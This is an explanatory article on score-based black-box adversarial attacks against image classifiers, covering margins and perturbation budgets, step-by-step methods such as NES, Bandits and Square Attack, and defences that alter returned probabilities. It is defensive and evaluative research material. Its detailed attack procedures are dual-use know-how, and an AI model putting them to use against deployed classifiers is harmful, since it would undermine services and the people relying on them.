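# Black-box adversarial attacks that use only softmax outputs, and whether output-level defences resist them

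## Softmax scores, adversarial examples and kinds of black-box attack

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and small deliberate changes to an input, often too faint for a person to notice, can make them assign the wrong class. Someone with a copy of the network can easily find such a change. But many classifiers run on a company's servers, where outsiders can only send inputs and read the replies. An attack under those conditions is called a black-box attack. If the reply includes a probability for every class, the attacker can alter the input slightly, check whether the probability of the original class went down, keep the alteration if it did, and repeat until the predicted class changes. Some defenders respond by altering the probabilities the network returns, without changing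 the network itself.

### Logits, softmax and the margin

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative or larger than one, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

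Below, "scores" means this vector of probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, which is also the class with the highest logit, because a larger logit gives a larger exponential.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and assigns an image the logits (5, 1, 0). The exponentials of these logits are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 152.1, gives softmax scores of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 (which add up to 1.001 because of rounding), so the predicted label is cat. The margin is the original class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 5 − 1 = 4, and the predicted label changes when the margin falls below zero.

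The scores do not reveal the logits themselves. Adding 100 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so (105, 101, 100) gives exactly the same scores as (5, 1, 0). Differences between logits do survive, though. In the ratio of two scores the shared denominator cancels, and taking the natural logarithm leaves

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j.$$

For the cat image, the logarithm of the ratio of the first score to the second is 4, which is the margin. Anyone who receives the scores can therefore compute the margin without seeing the logits, and only rounding limits the precision. If the scores are given to three decimal places, the cat image's margin must lie between about 3.97 and 4.02. Rounding removes much more information when the prediction is more confident. With logits (15, 1, 0), the second score is below one in a million, so the rounded scores are 1.000 and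 0.000, and the attacker learns only that the margin exceeds about 7.6.

Papers compute the margin in different ways. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, compute it from the logits. A defender does not know the true class of an incoming image, so for the defender they measure it from the predicted class. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, subtract the second-largest probability from the largest, which gives 0.958 for the cat image. This gap reaches zero when the predicted class flips and is never negative.

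The logit margin and the probability gap both reach zero at the same tie between two classes, but they change at different rates away from it. Lowering the cat logit from 5 to 4 reduces the logit margin from 4 to 3 and the probability gap from 0.958 to 0.890. Lowering it from 10 to 9 also reduces the margin by one, but the gap only falls from 0.9997 to 0.9992. An attacker who uses the raw gap on such a confident prediction therefore has to detect changes in the fourth decimal place. Taking logarithms of the probabilities undoes this compression if the model returns enough digits.

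### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, give a definition that fits most of this literature. Take a classifier $f$, a clean input $x_0$ and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. An adversarial example is any input $x$ with

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) \ne f(x_0).$$

The budget is there so that the picture still shows what it showed before. Without it, an attacker could swap the cat for a photograph of a dog and claim success. It is only a stand-in for human judgement, and researchers measure it in several norms. For a perturbation that changes three values by (3, −4, 0):

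- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4;
- the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$;
- the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, 2.

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, whereas an ℓ0 budget allows large changes to a few pixels. Some tests combine the two. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) studies attacks on ballot-reading classifiers, and one of its budgets lets the attacker change up to 20 pixels by at most 64/255 each.

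The budgets are written as fractions of 255 because computers store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of ℓ∞ = 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. Chen and colleagues use 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, allow 12.75/255, which is exactly 0.05 and about 1.6 times 8/255.

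A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. The choice of budget can greatly affect the result. Chen and colleagues attacked the same undefended network at two ℓ2 budgets using Square Attack, a random-search method. After 100 queries per image, the network still classified 81.53% of the test images correctly at a budget of 0.5, but only 12.77% at a budget of 2.5.

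An untargeted attack succeeds when the input gets any label other than the original one, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the input gets one particular wrong label, chosen in advance. A targeted attacker therefore has to push the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit below zero. For the cat image, an untargeted attacker has to close a gap of 4, and an attacker targeting fox has to close a gap of 5. In the same experiments by Chen and colleagues, at ℓ∞ = 8/255, accuracy after 100 queries was 39.38% under the untargeted attack and 75.59% under the targeted one. By 2,500 queries most of the difference had gone (0.09% against 2.84%), so on an undefended model the harder goal mainly slows the attack.

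### What the attacker can see

Researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows about the target model and what comes back from it during the search.

| Setting | What the attacker holds | What the target returns during the search |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target model, with its parameters and gradients | Everything |
| Transfer | A substitute model, with full access to it | Nothing, in the strict version |
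| Score-based | No model | The class probabilities for each query |
| Label-only | No model | The predicted class for each query |

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel would move the margin, and then change the image in the most damaging direction. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) report in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* that this succeeds almost 100% of the time on undefended networks within a few iterations.

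A transfer attacker runs the same kind of gradient attack on a substitute, hoping that the result also fools the target. This often works because models trained on the same data tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the strict version, in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while building the adversarial example. In a looser version, which Li and colleagues also count as transfer, the attacker first trains the substitute to imitate the target's outputs, which takes many queries. They judge transfer attacks less successful than attacks that query the target directly, since the substitute may differ considerably from the target.

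A score-based attacker cannot compute the model's gradients but sees scores that respond to small changes in the input. If a slight alteration of the cat image moves its logits from (5, 1, 0) to (4.8, 1.1, 0), the top probability drops from 0.976 to 0.968 and the logit margin from 4 to 3.7. The label is still cat, but the attacker now knows that the alteration helped. Papers differ on whether the attacker gets logits or probabilities. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) defines score-based attacks by their use of logits, whereas Dashtbani and colleagues refer to all or some elements of the probability vector. The distinction hardly matters when the attacker gets the full vector at good precision, because the log-ratio identity then gives the differences between logits.

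A label-only attacker would see no change in the output after the same alteration of the cat image. Papers also call this setting decision-based or hard-label. To work without scores, the attacker usually starts with a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong, then shrinks the difference from the original step by step while checking that the label stays wrong. Chen and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both say this takes thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks. Both groups were proposing defences against score-based attacks only, so they had a reason to stress the difference.

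### Counting successes and queries

The query budget is the maximum number of times the attacker may query the model for one input. It is a proxy for the money, time and risk of detection that an attack involves. When Li and colleagues tested a commercial image service in 2020, 1,000 queries cost $1.50, so using a budget of 10,000 would have cost $15 per image. Limits vary widely between studies. Javeri and colleagues allow 1,000 queries, Fu and colleagues allow 2,500, and Dashtbani and colleagues allow 10,000.

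The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose label flips within both the query budget and the perturbation budget. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative evaluation of black-box attacks, also defines success as misclassification within both budgets. Papers differ in which of these conditions they enforce, and *Back in Black* argues that comparing their success rates is then a fallacy.

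Defenders often report accuracy under attack, which is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Converting this to a success rate requires knowing which inputs were attacked. Fu and colleagues start from 1,000 images that the undefended model classifies correctly, so for that model an accuracy under attack of 1.6% means a success rate of 98.4%. Chen and colleagues use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and their undefended network classifies 94.78% of them correctly before any attack. When its accuracy falls to 39.38%, the attack has succeeded on about 58% of the images the network had classified correctly, and the remaining errors were present before the attack.

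A third common figure, the average number of queries, is the easiest to misread. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, follows the usual convention of averaging over successful attacks only, and treats a lower average as better for the attack. Suppose an attack succeeds on all five images in a test, using 10, 40, 100, 300 and 550 queries, an average of 200. A defence then stops the attack on the last three images but has no effect on the first two. The success rate falls to 40%, and the average falls to 25. Judged by the average, the attack appears eight times as efficient, although no image became easier to attack.

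Published results show the same effect on a larger scale. Javeri and colleagues ran Square Attack against a CIFAR-10 network with and without their defence, which alters the returned probabilities. The defence reduced the success rate from 99.38% to 30.71% and the average number of queries from 112.46 to 11.10. The average does not always fall with the success rate. Dashtbani and colleagues tested one setting of their own defence against Bandits and NES, two attacks that estimate gradients from the scores. The success rate of Bandits fell from 100% to 1.56% and its average from 213.42 queries to 4.4, presumably because the few images on which it still succeeded were already close to a class boundary. The success rate of NES fell only from 99.48% to 73.03%, and its average rose from 346.56 queries to 1,388.61.

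Li and colleagues warn that averaging queries over successful attacks alone flatters attacks with a low success rate, so they also report an average over all images and the area under the curve of success rate against queries. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counts every failed attack as using the full budget of 10,000 queries. If the same rule is applied to the Square Attack figures of Javeri and colleagues, with their budget of 1,000, the average rises from about 118 queries to about 696 instead of falling from 112 to 11. This corrected average depends on where the experimenter stopped, since an attack that failed at 1,000 queries might have succeeded at 1,500 or never. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) avoids this problem by plotting the average number of queries at each success rate,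 so that readers can compare attacks at the same success rate. Where a paper gives only an average over successes, the success rate is the number to read first.

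## How an attack searches using scores alone

A score-based attacker tries to minimise the margin, or a similar loss computed from the scores. Fu and colleagues write the procedure as a loop that generates a new image in each round and stops when the margin is negative or the query budget runs out. Generating each image can take several queries, so a budget of 1,000 queries may allow far fewer than 1,000 rounds.

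Javeri and colleagues divide these attacks into two families. In gradient estimation, the attacker measures how tiny changes to the image affect the margin, then moves the image in the direction that should lower the margin fastest. In random search, the attacker tries a change, often a fairly large one, and keeps it if the margin falls.

### Estimating a gradient from differences

The gradient of the margin $f$ has one entry for each pixel value, the rate at which the margin rises with that value. An attacker who cannot compute the gradient can approximate each entry with two queries, one with the value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered:

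$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is the vector that changes the $i$-th value only. This is a finite-difference estimate.

Take an imaginary image with two pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose its margin is $f(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1^2 - 2x_2 + 0.5$. The attacker does not know this formula and can only query points. At (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 0.5. With $h = 0.01$, the four queries give

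- $f(0.51, 0.5) = 0.5404$ and $f(0.49, 0.5) = 0.4604$, so $\hat g_1 = 0.08/0.02 = 4$;
- $f(0.5, 0.51) = 0.48$ and $f(0.5, 0.49) = 0.52$, so $\hat g_2 = -0.04/0.02 = -2$.

The margin should therefore fall if the attacker lowers the first value and raises the second. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can move to (0.4, 0.6), where a fifth query confirms that the margin is −0.06 and the label has flipped. On a real network the gradient changes along the way, so the attacker takes many small steps, re-estimates the gradient at each one, and clips the image back into the budget whenever a step leaves it.

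Estimating one gradient this way takes two queries per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each gradient takes 6,144 queries, more than many studies allow for the whole attack. Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, accepts images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each gradient takes 536,406 queries. A targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients.

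A smaller step $h$ gives a better approximation in principle, but it also shrinks the difference the attacker must read from the scores. With $h = 0.0001$, the first two margins in the example become about 0.5004 and 0.4996. Both round to 0.500 at three decimal places, so the estimated gradient entry is zero.

### Cutting the cost: ZOO, NES and Bandits

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used finite differences to attack deep networks without estimating the whole gradient. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means minimising a function using only its values. In each round, their program picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their gradient entries, and adjusts only those values. They set $h$ to 0.0001, far below the 1/255 gap between neighbouring values in a stored image, so the attack requires a model that accepts unrounded inputs. Their loss uses the logarithms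 of the probabilities, which they found essential because well-trained networks are often highly confident.

To reduce the number of values to search on ImageNet, the attacker looks for a pattern of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values) and enlarges it to 299 × 299 before adding it to the photograph. If a pattern this small can't change the label, the attacker continues with 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128, sampling more often from regions where earlier changes were large.

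Chen, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs using only the smallest pattern and at most 1,500 rounds per image. At 256 queries a round, that is up to 384,000 queries per image, still fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. Making the network classify a bagel as a grand piano was harder. It took 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, and the attempt failed when they did not start with a small pattern and enlarge it in stages. ZOO minimises the size of the perturbation together with the loss and has no fixed perturbation budget, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those of later attacks.

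Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies or NES, draws random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, queries a point on each side of the image along every direction, and averages the directions, each weighted by the difference it produced:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\,u_i.$$

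In the two-pixel example, take the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with $\sigma = 0.01$. Moving $\sigma$ forward and backward along the first direction gives margins of 0.5204 and 0.4804. Their difference divided by 0.02 is 2, and multiplying the direction by 2 gives (2, 2). Along the second direction, the margins are 0.5604 and 0.4404, which give 6 and therefore (6, −6). The average of (2, 2) and (6, −6) is (4, −2), the same gradient as before. The match is exact because two perpendicular directions cover a two-dimensional space. With the first direction alone, the estimate would have been (2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel.

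A real attack uses far fewer directions than there are pixel values. For images with 268,203 values, Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient from 50 query points, using 25 random Gaussian directions and their opposites. They tested targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, giving each of 1,000 images a randomly chosen target class. The attack reached the target on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They reported that it needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation, but acknowledged that they could not compare it directly with ZOO because the norms differed.

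Even an estimate this rough can be good enough. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested this in *Prior Convictions* by taking the true gradient, keeping the correct sign for a random 20% of the entries and giving the rest random signs. Since random signs are right half the time, about 60% of all the signs were correct. After a single step of 0.05 in every pixel value, more than 60% of the images were misclassified. A small bias in the right direction, spread over a quarter of a million values, evidently adds up to a large change in the margin.

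The same three researchers proved that NES is nearly equivalent to least-squares estimation, which is optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Reducing the number of queries further therefore required prior knowledge of the gradient, and they found two sources of it. The gradients at successive steps of an attack point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries, so the attacker can estimate one entry for a whole tile of pixels.

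The Bandits attack is named after a class of problems in which a player chooses an action and learns only the loss from that action. It keeps an estimate of the gradient from one step to the next. In each round, the program makes two variants of the estimate by shifting it slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction. It queries the model with the image displaced along each variant, then corrects the estimate in proportion to the difference in loss. It then moves the image a step along the corrected estimate. The correction takes two queries per round, compared with 50 for an NES estimate, because the program reuses what it has already measured.

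On Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ constraint and at most 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandits on 4.6%. Successful attacks took an average of 1,735 queries with NES and 1,117 with Bandits. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 703. A version of Bandits that reused old gradients but did not tile the pixels failed about half as often as NES. Its average was slightly higher than that of NES, at 1,781 queries, because it also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, it averaged 1,214.

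Attacks that use tiling and reuse still depend on small differences. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that NES performs better on some target networks than on others, probably because some networks do not respond smoothly to small changes, which makes the estimates unstable.

### Random search: SimBA and SignHunter

A random-search attacker does without the gradient. Given the current image $x_t$, the attacker draws a change $\mu u_t$, queries the changed image, and looks at

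$$\Delta_t = f(x_t + \mu u_t) - f(x_t).$$

If $\Delta_t$ is negative, the changed image becomes the current one. Otherwise the attacker discards it and tries another change.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the attacker starts by raising the first value by 0.1. The margin rises from 0.5 to 0.94, so the attacker rejects the change. Lowering the same value by 0.1 instead reduces the margin to 0.14, so the attacker accepts that change. Raising the second value by 0.1 then brings the margin to −0.06. The attacker has reached the same adversarial example as with gradient estimation, but only needed to know whether each change lowered the margin, not by how much.

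SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), is close to the simplest possible version. The attacker fixes a set of mutually perpendicular directions in advance and works through them in random order, using each once. A direction can be a single pixel value or a cosine wave across the whole image. As *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021) sets out the step, the attacker first adds a small amount of the direction, keeps it if the probability of the correct class falls, and otherwise tries subtracting it. Each direction thus costs at most two queries. The total change is easy to bound, because perpendicular steps add up by Pythagoras. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the bound for $T$ steps of length $\varepsilon$ as

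$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2 \le T\varepsilon^2,$$

so 100 steps of length 0.2 produce an ℓ2 norm of at most 2.

The perpendicular directions are also a weakness. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues point out in *Square Attack* (2019) that SimBA makes only a small change at each step and that later steps cannot undo a bad one. In their ImageNet test on Inception v3, with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries, SimBA with cosine waves failed on 35.5% of images and Bandits on 9.8%. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built a fixed set of directions from the gradients of substitute networks. This set clearly beat single pixels but did only about as well as cosine waves, which suggests that cosine waves are already near the limit for any one fixed set.

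SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, is based on the observation that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change every pixel value by the full budget, up or down. The attacker therefore only has to find the right sign for each value. SignHunter divides the image into large blocks, tries the opposite sign for a whole block, keeps whichever sign gives the better loss, and repeats with smaller blocks. The paper describes this as estimating the signs of the gradient, but the method finds those signs by comparing losses, so it uses the scores in the same way as random search.

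### Square Attack step by step

Square Attack also keeps the perturbation at the full budget and places its changes at random positions, with no fixed grid. For an ℓ∞ budget $\epsilon$, Andriushchenko and colleagues give this loop:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift every colour channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. Query the result and record its margin.
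2. Look up the current size of the square. It covers a fraction $p$ of the image, so its side is about $\sqrt{p}$ times the image's width. The fraction starts at 0.05.
3. Choose a position for the square at random. For each colour channel, choose $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
4. Clip the result so that no value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ or leaves the valid range.
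5. Query the new image. If its margin is lower than the lowest so far, keep it; otherwise go back to the previous image.
6. Stop if the label has flipped or the queries have run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

The $2\epsilon$ in step 3 is enough to move a value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Suppose a pixel value was 100 in the original image, the budget $\epsilon$ is 8, and the value is now 108. Subtracting 16 takes it to 92. Adding 16 takes it to 124, and clipping returns it to 108. Either way, all the values in the square end up shifted in the same direction from the original within each colour channel.

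The squares shrink during the search. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the program halves $p$ after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 rounds and then four more times. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the first squares are 7 pixels across and the last are single pixels. Every round uses one query. The procedure is more complicated for an ℓ2 budget because all pixels share one total, so the program removes the perturbation from one window of the image and uses the freed budget in another.

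Square Attack changes square regions because convolutional networks slide small filters over the image, and a filter responds most when the change fills its whole window. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the largest number of complete windows. With 36 pixels and 3 × 3 filters, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 windows and a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10. In their experiments on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, and a variant that changed the same number of scattered pixels needed 339. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. Their proof that the search converges covers a less effective variant, which averaged 153 queries.

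The choice of loss also affects the search. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) notes that the margin loss implicitly follows the nearest class boundary, because it always compares the original class with the highest-scoring other class. If the attacker minimises only the original class's probability, the lost probability can spread over many classes, and the search drifts without any of them overtaking the original class.

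### Changing only a few pixels

Under an ℓ0 budget, the attacker has to choose which pixels to change as well as their new colours. There are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, even before choosing colours. *Sparse-RS* (2020) uses random search, with proposals designed for scattered pixels, small patches or frames around the image. For scattered pixels, it reports a higher success rate than the best white-box attacks of the time, which suggests that gradients are less useful for choosing which pixels to change.

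As Javeri and colleagues describe it, BruSLeAttack (2024) copies pixels into the original image from a synthetic image fixed in advance, so it only has to search for their positions, not their colours. It records the results of earlier replacements and uses Bayesian updating to favour positions that have helped before. Dashtbani and colleagues consider it the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks, and *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses it as the reference attack for the same reason.

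### What each family needs from the scores

Gradient estimation uses the size of small score differences, even when the attacker then moves each pixel only by the sign of its estimated gradient entry. The sizes determine how much weight each random direction gets. In the NES example, the two directions had weights of 2 and 6. If the attacker had kept only the signs of those weights, the estimate would have been (1, 0) instead of (4, −2), with no information about the second pixel.

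Small random errors in the margin should hurt gradient estimation more than random search, unless the attacker uses extra queries to average them out. Random search uses only the sign of the difference between two margins, and that difference is usually larger than those used to estimate gradients. Suppose every margin the attacker computes contains an error of up to 0.01. A finite-difference estimate can then be wrong by as much as 1 in each entry with $h = 0.01$, and by as much as 100 with $h = 0.0001$. In the random search above, the margin fell from 0.5 to 0.14, and an error of 0.01 does not affect that comparison. To mislead random search reliably, a defender has to reverse comparisons, so that a worse image appears to be a better one. As the squares shrink, however, so do the changes in the margin, and noise or rounding can then hide their sign.

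An experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues supports part of this account. They attacked a handwritten-digit network whose training had included adversarial examples and whose gradients were known to be a poor guide to its weaknesses. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, a white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts left accuracy at 36.0%, and Bandits left it at 32.4%. Square Attack, which relies on comparisons alone, reduced it to 2.4%. But needing only the sign is an advantage only if the attack also proposes changes worth testing. SimBA and SignHunter rely on comparisons alone too, yet they left accuracy at 75.8% and 94.9%. The researchers attribute SignHunter's failure to the narrow set of perturbations that its ℓ2 version searches.

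### Success rates without a defence

Javeri and colleagues ran four of these attacks on an undefended ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, allowing up to 1,000 queries per image. In the last column below, each failure counts as 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Family | Norm of the budget | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Random search | ℓ∞ | 99.38% | 112 | 118 |
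| SignHunter | Random search | ℓ∞ | 98.97% | 230 | 238 |
| Bandits | Gradient estimation | ℓ∞ | 98.03% | 186 | 202 |
| Square Attack | Random search | ℓ2 | 87.76% | 466 | 532 |
| Bandits | Gradient estimation | ℓ2 | 82.68% | 546 | 624 |
| BruSLeAttack | Random search | ℓ0 | 79.78% | 235 | 390 |

The ℓ2 success rates are lower partly because the ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is tighter. Changing all 3,072 values by the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 2.8. The ℓ∞ success rates are too close together to say much about which family is stronger.

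The attacks differ more clearly on ImageNet. With the same ℓ∞ budget and query limit, Square Attack succeeded on 99.47% of images against ResNet-50, and Bandits succeeded on 87.05%. Against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the rates were 97.90% and 76.46%. A transformer does not slide small filters over the image as a convolutional network does, so the argument about filter windows cannot fully explain why squares work.

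Andriushchenko and colleagues had found the same ranking on ResNet-50 with a limit of 10,000 queries. Square Attack had no failures and averaged 73 queries, SignHunter failed on 0.1% of images and averaged 129, and Bandits failed on 1.4% and averaged 727. They were testing their own attack, so the later result from a group of defenders is useful confirmation. Bandits averaged only 252 queries in the later test, most likely because its limit of 1,000 queries cut off the images that needed more. On VGG-16, another convolutional ImageNet network, Square Attack's median was a single query, so for at least half of the images it fooled, the random stripes were enough without using the scores to guide a search.

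These are a small sample of the published attacks. *BlackboxBench* implements 29 attacks that query the target and 30 that rely on transfer, and its 14,950 evaluations cover CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Some newer attacks try to improve on pure score-based search by using more information. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* takes search directions from substitute networks and tests them with the target's scores. It reports that this combination is extremely effective when the substitutes were trained for the same task. *Opportunistic Target Selection* needs no substitute. The attacker starts with an untargeted search, chooses a wrong class during the search, and then targets it.

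## Why test a defence that changes only the output

Score-based attacks such as Square Attack and Bandits choose each step from the scores the network returns, so a defender can disrupt them by changing only those scores. This looks like weak protection, because the network still makes every mistake it made before. But testing such a defence isolates the role of the scores. The network is no more robust than before, so if an attack fails more often, it must have depended on the scores.

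### The same adversarial examples before and after

Write $h(x)$ for the scores the network computes and $h'(x)$ for the scores the user receives. A label-preserving defence satisfies

$$\arg\max_i h'_i(x) = \arg\max_i h_i(x) \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

Whether an input is an adversarial example depends only on its distance from the original and on the labels, so the defended and undefended models, which assign the same labels, have the same adversarial examples. If the undefended network labels an altered cat image as a dog, an attacker can send the same file to the defended network and get "dog" again.

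A defence that changes only the output can still make adversarial examples much harder to find. When Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack for 2,500 queries per image at ℓ∞ = 8/255, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell to 0.09% with unaltered scores and to 80.59% with altered ones. So about 80% of the test images have an adversarial example that Square Attack can find with unaltered scores but missed with altered ones. This inference is very slightly inexact because the defence does change labels, though very rarely. Accuracy on clean images was 94.78% without the defence and 94.84% with it, a difference Chen and colleagues attribute to randomness.

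Adversarial training changes the network itself. For each training image, a program searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss $\ell$, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed image:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Bigr].$$

Adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes, so that some images no longer have any adversarial example within the budget. In the same Square Attack test, an adversarially trained network kept an accuracy of 67.44%. That is lower than the 80.59% achieved with altered scores, but part of it probably reflects a more robust model, while none of the gain from altering scores does. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked a different adversarially trained CIFAR-10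 network with full access to its gradients. With almost the same budget, they could reduce its accuracy only to 47%.

The main practical reason to change only the output is that it takes less computation than adversarial training. According to Chen and colleagues, adversarial training takes several times the usual training computation, and their adversarially trained network classified only 87.02% of clean images correctly. Altering the scores needs no retraining and works on a network that someone else trained. It raised the time per image from 1.016 to 1.163 milliseconds, about 14%, and the extra time does not grow with the size of the network. Chen and colleagues also point out that this attacker receives only the scores. Changes to the input, the weights or the output all reach the attacker as different scores, so the defender may as well change the scores directly.

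### Returning the label alone

A defender could go further and return only the predicted class. No label-preserving defence can conceal more than that, because the class with the largest altered score is still the predicted class, and an attacker can use it to run a label-only attack. Fu and colleagues accordingly say that their defence does not affect such attacks.

Label-only output is a natural control. If a defence computes the returned scores from the true scores alone, the best attack on the returned scores must succeed at least as often as the best label-only attack with the same budgets. It cannot succeed more often than the best attack on the true scores, because an attacker who had those could apply the same alteration. Where a defence falls between these limits depends on how much useful information its scores still contain.

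Labels can reveal more than one might expect. Take a linear classifier with two classes and margin $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. If the attacker moves an input in a direction $u$ that lowers the margin, the label flips after a distance

$$t = \frac{f(x)}{-\,w \cdot u}.$$

For a fixed $u$, this distance is proportional to the margin, so the attacker can compare the margins of two images by measuring how far each can move before its label flips. The relation is only approximate for deep networks, because they are not linear. A binary search of ten queries locates the flip to about a thousandth of the original interval. If the scores are unaltered, the attacker can measure the margin with one query.

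In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on a privacy problem. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data, usually from the model's higher confidence on records it was trained on. A defence called MemGuard changes the confidence scores but not the predicted label. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses; random guessing would give 50%.

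| Dataset | Score-based attack, no defence | Score-based attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard | Calling every misclassified record a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 73.9 |
| Purchase | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 67.1 |
| Location | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 | 72.1 |
| Adult | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

The score-based attack did worse against MemGuard than the crude rule in the last column, which needs only one label per record. An attacker with more information should not do worse, so the attack must have been using the scores badly. Its earlier users had tuned it on undefended models. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the crude rule as a routine check for this kind of masking. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that a label-only attack also gets round HAMP, a newer defence that combines modified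 training with outputs stripped of their confidence information. The attack identified 28.5% of a set of deliberately mislabelled training records while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

The same check works for adversarial examples. If Square Attack does worse on altered scores than a label-only attack with the same budgets, it is using the model's output poorly. But altering scores may still help against adversarial examples, despite the privacy results. In membership inference, about 2,500 label queries were enough to match the best score-based attack on CIFAR-10. Searches for adversarial examples need far more queries with labels alone than with scores, so a defence that really reduced attackers to labels would mean they need more queries for each example.

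### What a failed attack can and cannot show

If an attack still succeeds against altered scores, those scores probably still guide the search. But on some images, Square Attack's random starting stripes fool the network without any guidance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends trying more than 10,000 random perturbations per image as a sanity check. Trying as many random perturbations as the attack is allowed queries would show how much of its success comes from luck.

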